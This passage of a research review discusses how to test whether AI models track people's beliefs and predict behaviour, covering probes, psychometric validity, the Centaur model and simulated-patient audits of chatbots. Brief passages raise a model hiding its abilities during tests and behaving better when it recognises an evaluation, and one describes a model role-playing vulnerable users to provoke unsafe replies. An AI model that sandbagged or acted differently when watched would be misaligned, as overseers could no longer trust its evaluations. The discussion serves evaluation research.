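4. They change the model's state, for example by adding a multiple of *w* to *h*, and ask what she believes.

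The stories have to include cases where the character's belief differs from both the label and the contents. Otherwise the probe could succeed by detecting only the label, which involves no theory of mind.

If the probe works on new stories, the model contains information about the belief but may not use it. Step 4 tests whether it does. If the change makes the model answer "chocolate" instead of "popcorn" when asked what the woman thinks, the altered activity affects the answer. The evidence is stronger if the model still gives the correct answer when asked what is in the bag, because the change has then affected how the model represents her belief without affecting how it represents the facts.

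Nguyen's survey, which also appears in *ToM4AI 2025* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), describes experiments of this kind. Probes could detect characters' beliefs, and using the probes to change the model's state significantly affected its answers to false-belief questions. Probes were more accurate on larger models and on models with additional training. Even Pythia-70m, a tiny model, accurately represented the facts from an all-knowing point of view, which is much easier because it requires tracking only what is in the bag, not what the woman thinks is in it.

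Probes can distinguish between failures that produce the same wrong answer. If a probe finds no trace of the character's belief, the model may never have worked it out. If the probe finds the right belief, the model had the information but failed to use it, as Llama 2 did with its predictions. These two problems would need different remedies. Nguyen's survey also raises the possibility that a model could deliberately hide its abilities during a test, and a probe relies less on the model's cooperation than a question does.

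Researchers train probes on invented stories, where they know what each character believes. They have no such answer key for a real user's beliefs, and emotion tests have the same problem. Using a probe also requires access to the model's internals, which companies seldom give to outsiders.

Yin and colleagues correctly object that structured representations do not prove consciousness, any more than face-selective neurons prove that a brain region experiences faces. But the experiments do not need to prove consciousness. Somebody deciding whether to rely on a chatbot wants to know whether it tracks what users believe and acts accordingly, which is a separate question from whether it experiences anything.

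### Whether human tests measure the same thing in machines

*Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) raises a more damaging objection, to the tests themselves. It compares giving a psychological test to a language model with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot is dead.

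Psychologists choose and check test questions using a particular group of people. A simple model of an answer is

*X*ᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ.

Here *X*ᵢ is the score on question *i*, ξ is the trait the test is meant to measure, αᵢ is a baseline, εᵢ is noise, and λᵢ measures how strongly the question reflects the trait. To compare two groups, psychologists need "measurement invariance", meaning that people with the same ξ have the same distribution of scores whichever group they are in. If λᵢ is large for children but close to zero for a model that has memorised the question, a correct answer is good evidence of the trait in a child but almost no evidence of it in the model.

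Personality test scores can easily mislead. Suppose a test asks people to rate "I am talkative" and "I am quiet" from 1 to 5, and reverses the second score. A model that answers 4 to both gets 4 and 2, and its average of 3 looks like that of a moderately sociable person. Sühr and colleagues report this pattern in real models. They also cite *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung and others, 2025), which found that tests of sexism, racism and morality designed for people failed to predict how models behaved in related tasks. The paper uses the term "ecological validity" for how well test results carry over to real-world settings.

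The main reply Sühr and colleagues discuss is that benchmarks have driven progress in machine learning because they often rank models in the same order even when the questions change. They agree that benchmarks are useful for this, but say that the rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, and that this stability doesn't support claims such as "this model has the theory of mind of a six-year-old".

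De Haan and colleagues offer a different defence. They treat acting as if one had a skill as equivalent to having it. On that view, a model need not pass for the same reasons as a child, as long as it keeps passing when the story changes. Riemer and colleagues similarly define theory of mind by what an agent can do, without requiring the agent to contain an explicit model of anyone. A false-belief question also has an advantage over a personality test because the story makes one answer correct.

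These defences are reasonable, but they cover only the behaviour that somebody has tested. Psychologists care about the popcorn item because a child's answer is evidence of other things about the child. Gong and colleagues cite studies in which people with better theory of mind tended to be more socially competent and cooperative. Nobody can assume the same connection in a machine, and Llama 2's play and the large gain on stories, which did not improve Llama's counselling, are evidence that it can fail. So the objection is right about scores that nobody has checked against conduct, but a test first developed for children could still be useful if its results predicted what a chatbot does with users.

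Yin and colleagues would go further and have researchers stop trying to raise models' scores and study people and AI systems working together instead. They cite an experiment in which an AI agent's theory of mind did not significantly affect its team's performance, but people's understanding of the agent helped. Testing people and AI together is closer to what matters, but it makes failures harder to explain. If a conversation goes badly, researchers still need to know whether the chatbot misread the user, read him correctly but ignored what he thought or felt, or chose a poor reply.

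According to ToM4AI's (2026) summary of a January 2026 workshop, the psychologist Geoff Bird also called for abandoning inadequate tests. He described the core of theory of mind as generalising about an individual's traits from one context to another. The popcorn item cannot test this because the woman appears in only a few sentences and the reader never learns what she is like.

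## Tests of predicting behaviour in new people and situations

The direct way to test whether a model of human behaviour generalises is to compare its forecasts with what new people do, or with what people do in new situations. A false-belief question has a single right answer, but people in the same situation often do different things, so the model has to give a probability to each thing a person might do.

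### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually score such forecasts by the average negative log-likelihood per choice,

score = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ,

where *N* is the number of choices and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the option the person took in choice *i*. Lower scores are better. If the model gave 90% to what the person did, that choice adds 0.11 to the total. If it gave only 1%, the choice adds 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive.

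Researchers need two other scores to interpret a model's score. The first is the score for guessing. With two options, a model that always assigns 50% to each scores ln 2, or 0.693. The second is the best achievable score, which is above zero because people are inconsistent. Suppose people choose the option they favour five times out of six and unpredictably choose the other one the rest of the time. Even a forecaster who knew everything else about them would have to give the favoured option a probability of 5/6, and would score about 0.45. Researchers can estimate this limit by giving people the same choices twice and counting how often they switch.

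Now suppose a model scores 0.52 with new people on a familiar task. Its share of what anyone could capture is

(0.693 − 0.52) / (0.693 − 0.45) = 71%.

If it scores 0.66 when the task changes, the same calculation gives 14%. The fall from 71% to 14% measures its failure to generalise.

This assumes that people are as consistent on the new task as on the old one. If the new task confuses them and the best possible score on it is 0.60, the model captures 35% of what it could. A fair comparison therefore needs a separate best possible score for each task.

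### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) ran a series of these tests on a model called Centaur. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out in ordinary language. It contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, in tasks such as learning which slot machine pays best, memorising things, sorting objects into categories and planning several moves ahead. They trained Centaur to predict only the words that recorded people's responses, not the instructions.

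The researchers compared Centaur with the original Llama and with specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of experiment. The table gives the average negative log-likelihoods:

| What was new | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The structure (three slot machines instead of two) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
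| The subject (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

For the first test, the researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. Its score of 0.44 means that it typically gave a probability of about 64% to what the person did, a clear but not dramatic improvement on the specialised models' 57%.

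Centaur's training data included the same task with a story about spaceships, so the carpet test changed only the wording. The change to three slot machines looks more demanding, but it was not far from the training data, which included games with two options and with more than three. Centaur did very well on this test, while the specialised model did little better than guessing, which scores 1.10 with three options.

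The logical reasoning test is the furthest from the training data, and Centaur's result on it is hard to interpret. The questions came from an American law school admission test, which normally offers five answers. Random guessing among five answers gives a score of 1.61. Centaur did better than Llama, but if participants always had five answers to choose from, it did no better than guessing.

Binz and colleagues report good results on six further experiments, including some on moral decisions and economic games. So there is decent evidence that Centaur generalises to new people and to moderately different experiments. But all of these tests are experiments with written instructions and usually little at stake, so they don't show how well Centaur would predict what a man who has just lost his job will tell a chatbot.

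### What the critics say

Centaur is given a person's earlier choices when it predicts their next one, which makes prediction easier than simulation. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice may score well on people who rarely change their minds, but if it had to simulate a person on its own, it would repeat one choice forever. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports a similar problem in Centaur, which predicts people well but generates behaviour that systematically diverges from theirs.

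Binz and colleagues had anticipated this worry and let Centaur run on its own responses in three experiments. In one, it earned an average of 54.1 points, close to the 52.8 that people earned. In another, it reproduced both the average and the range of strategies found among people. Both sets of results could be right, because a simulation can match people's average score and still differ from them in other ways or on other tasks. Anyone who uses Centaur to simulate people should therefore check it on the task in question.

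The commentary *Centaur*, named after the model, argues that the model has not faced severe tests, meaning tests of the particular effects that would distinguish psychological theories. It also argues that the model lacks the basic limits of a human mind, so it behaves in wildly implausible ways when someone makes simple changes to an experiment or gives it absurd instructions. Even if the model did behave like a person, the commentary adds, psychologists might learn nothing from it about why people behave as they do.

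The second objection matters most for trust. People can repeat back only a handful of digits, for example, and such limits affect how they cope with a complicated form. A model without these limits could predict behaviour well in ordinary experiments but fail badly when the form gets longer.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, argue that it is an "ascription fallacy" to conclude that a machine such as Centaur works as people do because it produces the same output. An aeroplane flies, but it would teach engineers little about birds' wings. Centaur was trained to match human choices, so one would expect a good match whatever goes on inside it.

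Some other language models fitted people's choices in the two-step task, the one with the spaceships, about as well as Centaur did, and in some cases the differences were not statistically significant. These models had no special training on the task and received only a description of its structure. This is one task, so the result does not show that Centaur's training was useless elsewhere. But it weakens the argument that Centaur predicts people's choices in this task well because it has acquired something like a human mind.

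Centaur's internal activity also became better at predicting brain scans after training. Da Pelo and colleagues argue that this correlation could arise because the model and the people were dealing with the same task. They found that models without this training could match brain scans similarly well.

Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur leads away from a unified theory of cognition and towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". He notes that Centaur's creators first called it a unified model of human cognition and toned this down when they published. The published paper calls a predictive model a step towards a theory, and includes a case study that uses Centaur to improve a theory. This is a reasonable reply to the complaint that prediction is not explanation, because the paper no longer claims that prediction is enough, but it does not answer the complaint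 about absurd instructions.

The dispute extends beyond Centaur. In *When prediction replaces explanation*, Knauff, Butz and colleagues (2026) call this replacement a threat to psychological science. *The Integration of Explanation and Prediction in Behavioral Science*, published in *Current Directions in Psychological Science* in April 2026, criticises both sides. Researchers who look for explanations often study one cause at a time and establish that it has some effect, but not how large the effect is or how the cause combines with others. Researchers who look for predictions learn how factors combine, but the patterns they find may not reflect causes or hold when conditions change. The article calls for models that predict accurately and have a causal interpretation.

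### When prediction is enough

Whether this dispute matters to a system's users depends on what the system does. Suppose a clinic uses a model to forecast which patients will miss their appointments, and sends those patients a reminder. The clinic can compare the forecasts with attendance every week. If the forecasts are accurate and the clinic doesn't change how it uses them, it doesn't need to know why patients miss appointments.

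Now suppose the clinic has some extra money and could either send more reminders or pay for taxis. Two patients may each have a 40% chance of missing an appointment, one because she forgets and the other because she cannot afford the bus. A reminder would help only the first, but the forecast is the same for both. With a process model that represented forgetting and cost separately, the clinic could work out what to do for each patient.

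The clinic could also manage without a process model by randomly sending reminders to some patients and taxis to others, and comparing the results. The case for a process model is therefore strongest where nobody can run such an experiment, because it would be dangerous or because the situation is too rare or does not exist yet. For example, a developer cannot give careless replies to randomly chosen suicidal people to measure the effect. The case is also strong for inferring what people want, since a model can correctly predict every choice a person makes and still be wrong about what that person wants.

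A process model is worth having because a correct one should keep working when circumstances change. Researchers have to check that it does, since a model with a wrong account of people's mental steps can generalise worse than a model with no account at all. The specialised model in the slot machine test was a psychologists' model of how people choose, and it scored 0.98 when a third machine appeared.

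### Simulated patients for testing chatbots

Developers can also test an AI system on simulated users before real people depend on it. For example, in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, three psychiatrists wrote descriptions of users with one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment. The depressed user, for instance, is hopeless and withdrawn and neglects himself. The psychiatrists created 30 profiles by combining each vulnerability with each of six things a user might want from a chatbot, such as agreement with a distorted belief, permission to do something risky or help in playing down symptoms.

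A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then played each user. It was told to stay in character and try to draw an unsafe reply without openly asking how to harm anyone. As each user, it held three conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine chatbots, 810 in total. Another language model scored the chatbots' replies from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk.

The chatbots behaved worst with the users who had psychosis or mania, and their behaviour became more worrying as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the safest of the nine, with an average score of 1.0 for concerning behaviour. Because Claude had also played the users and scored the individual turns, the researchers repeated its audit with GPT-5 in both roles. Claude's score rose to 1.9, still below the 3.0 of the next best chatbot in the original audit.

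Simulation also allows an experiment that nobody could do with a patient. The researchers replaced the chatbot's first seriously worrying reply in a conversation with a safer one and reran the conversation from there. The chatbot's later replies were also less worrying, and the difference was still detectable after five turns. This is direct evidence about the effect of a reply, though only in conversations with a simulated person.

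### How doctors checked the results

Twenty-seven doctors in Britain and the United States gave 488 ratings of 375 exchanges, each made up of one message from a simulated user and a chatbot's answer. The doctors did not know which chatbot had written the answer or how the automated judge had scored it.

They rated 44% of the users' messages as reading like a real person's, another 36% as broadly plausible, and only 1% as clearly artificial.

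The doctors' ratings of how worrying the chatbot's answer was correlated at 0.49 with the automated judge's scores, and at only 0.41 with one another. If the doctors disagree because of independent errors, a judge that matched their shared view exactly would correlate at about √0.41 = 0.64 with a single doctor. The judge's 0.49 would then correspond to a correlation of about 0.77 with that shared view. So the judge seems to be at least as good as one more doctor.

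One more doctor may not be a high standard, since ten of the 27 gave a specialty and none of those ten was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist also scored a third of the conversations in full and agreed with the judge much more closely (0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but he was an author of the study and had helped to write the profiles. Scores from two language models acting as judges had a correlation of 0.91, so the scores do not depend much on which of these models is used. The scores could still be wrong, because both models could make the same mistakes.

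The check on realism is also narrow, because a doctor who reads a single message cannot tell whether the whole conversation develops as a patient's would. No one compared the simulated users with actual patients. The study describes them as approximations, "not empirically calibrated digital twins of real patients", and says that the audit is for comparing chatbots, not for predicting what will happen to an individual.

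This limits what a developer can conclude from a pass more than from a failure. If a chatbot encourages a plausible simulated user to stop sleeping, the developer knows it can do so, even if few real users write that way. But a chatbot that behaves well with all 30 simulated users may still fail with a person unlike any of them. The failure rate also doesn't indicate how often real users come to harm, because the simulated users were trying to provoke failures.

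### Where simulated patients differ from people

Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, trained one of Google's smaller models to interview psychiatric patients by having it practise on simulated ones. They then compared the trained model with the original in 60 scenarios, once with simulated patients and once with psychiatrists playing the patients. Few studies compare the two settings directly.

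Training helped in both settings. When psychiatrists played the patients, a separate panel of psychiatrists preferred the trained model's interview in 77% of the scenarios, so the simulation had correctly predicted that training would help.

The simulation was much less accurate about the details. The trained model took a median of 16 turns per interview with simulated patients, but 60 with psychiatrists. Scored by the same automated judge on a scale from 0 to 1, the gain from training was 0.34 with simulated patients and 0.21 with psychiatrists, so the simulation overstated the gain by about 60%. It also gave little indication of which scenarios would benefit, since the correlation between the gains in the two settings was 0.14 (95% interval −0.12 to 0.40).

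One likely reason for the exaggeration is that the researchers tested the trained model on the same patient simulator it had practised on. The model may have learned what makes these simulated patients open up, which may not work on anyone else. When developers train and test with the same simulated users, their results are likely to look too good.

The psychiatrists were also acting. They know what a clinician needs to hear, and they followed a script about when to reveal it. The gap between simulated and real patients could be larger than the one Schmidgall and colleagues measured, or of a different kind.

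In 256 scenarios with simulated patients, written to provoke mistakes, the trained model failed to send 12.9% of the patients for urgent care when they needed it, down from 30.5% before training. Many of the remaining failures involved a crisis that the patient had hidden behind an ordinary complaint, a weakness that is relevant to the man with the dog.

### Better experiments and better data

Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, think that models of people often fail to generalise because the experiments behind them are too simple. In one study they cite, people who had to memorise the objects in a virtual home later recalled fewer of them than people who had come across them while searching for something. A model built on memorisation experiments would therefore get everyday memory wrong.

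Simple experiments can also make different theories look equally good. Suppose a student learns the way to the music school and notices a café just off the path. She might work out the route to the café when she wants coffee, or she might have rehearsed the detour beforehand and remembered it. Both methods are quick and lead to the same behaviour on a small map, but working out the route takes time on a large one, so a fast, correct turn towards the café there suggests that she had rehearsed it. A model based on rehearsal predicted people's behaviour in a large environment and then in a more realistic one.

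Carvalho and Lampinen recommend testing the same model in increasingly natural settings and sharing growing collections of tests among researchers. They prefer models built on a theory to black boxes like Centaur, though they accept that Centaur may help in designing experiments. To see where a model's forecasts begin to fail, a chatbot developer might test it first on volunteers discussing minor annoyances, then on people who have recently lost a job, and then on some of them over months of use.

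*Cognitive Dark Matter* focuses more on what the data leave out, since people never write down much of what they think and feel. It proposes three ways to recover some of this missing information. Researchers could fit cognitive models to large behavioural datasets and use the hidden quantities that the models infer. They could record more of the process behind people's behaviour, for example by tracking eye movements or asking people to think aloud. They could also record brain activity alongside behaviour. According to the paper's survey, the large brain-imaging datasets mostly concern vision and language, which AI systems already handle well, while research on empathy and social reasoning consists mainly of small, short studies.

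Thinking aloud seems the most practical of these for chatbots. If someone says "I'm not going to mention the pills" while typing a cheerful message, researchers learn what the message hides. But people may write differently when they have to narrate their thoughts, and brain scans do not come with labels such as "hopeless". Data on what people hide would also be useful to anyone who wanted to manipulate them.

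In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) list a proposal that aims to combine broad coverage with readable parts. It would scale up existing explicit models of how people reason under uncertainty, using large neural networks and programming languages designed for probabilities. They expect this to help people verify how a system works and to help simulate human thinking. They also warn against copying the human mind wholesale, since people wage war and are easy to manipulate, and they acknowledge that many of the ideas they review are at a very early stage.

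### The objection that nobody can verify the model

Even if a developer does all of this and the human model passes every test, a critic can still say that nobody has verified how well it predicts behaviour in the situations that matter. Advanced AI will put people in situations that no test has covered, partly because it will create new ones. For example, nobody has data on how people behave after ten years of taking advice from a machine that knows them better than their friends do. Centaur's results show that a model can be excellent on one new task and doubtful on another, and the developer cannot tell in advance how well it will do in future situations.

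Some evidence would reduce this worry, though none could remove it completely. Developers could publish their forecasts before each release, start with a small group of users and compare the forecasts with what happens. If accuracy fell slowly over many releases as conditions became less familiar, people would have some reason to extrapolate a little further, but much less if it fell suddenly.

It would also help if the model's confidence fell when its predictions became less accurate. Suppose a model is right only half the time on a new task with two options. If it gives its predictions 50% confidence, its average log loss is 0.693 (lower is better), and a chatbot using it can ask the user a question before acting. If it gives them 90% confidence, its loss rises to 1.20, and the chatbot will act on predictions that are wrong half the time. Researchers can test for this overconfidence on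 existing tasks, but a model that passes might still be overconfident on later ones.

The critic also argues that a system may behave differently during a test. One possible reason is that the test setup differs from ordinary use. The audit with simulated patients accessed the chatbots through a programming interface (API), without the memory, hidden instructions and extra safety filters that the public versions may have. A capable system might also behave better because it recognises a test. The researchers found no example of a chatbot recognising the audit, but a chatbot could notice without mentioning it.

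Developers could partly address this by testing the finished product and mixing test conversations with real ones. They could also check whether the system can tell the two apart, because if it can't, it has no basis for treating them differently. Researchers could train a probe on the system's internal activity to distinguish tests from real conversations. It would be reassuring if the probe did no better than chance, though the system might still detect something the probe misses.

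Finally, average accuracy hides the people whom a model gets wrong. In the earlier example, guessing scores 0.693 and the best possible score is 0.45. Suppose a model scores 0.45 for 98% of people but 1.5, far worse than guessing, for the other 2%. Its average is 0.471, which is 91% of the possible improvement over guessing. A developer who looked only at that figure would think the model worked well, even though it consistently misread one person in fifty.

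This part of the objection is the easiest to answer, at least in principle. Researchers can report scores for the people the model predicts worst as well as the average, and recruit people who are rare in the data, such as those with dementia. The rarer the failure they want to rule out, the more people they need. If they test 300 randomly chosen members of a group and find no serious misreading, they can be about 95% confident that the rate of such errors in that group is below 1%. To show that it is below one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 people.

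People who hide a plan to kill themselves behind a question about paperwork may be rare among a chatbot's users, and they are unlikely to volunteer for a study. Researchers could instead ask people who have survived such a crisis to share the messages they sent beforehand. They could mix a few hundred of these with similar messages from people who only wanted the paperwork, and so test a chatbot on cases that an average score can obscure. The test would still leave out people who did not survive, unless their families agreed to share what they had written.
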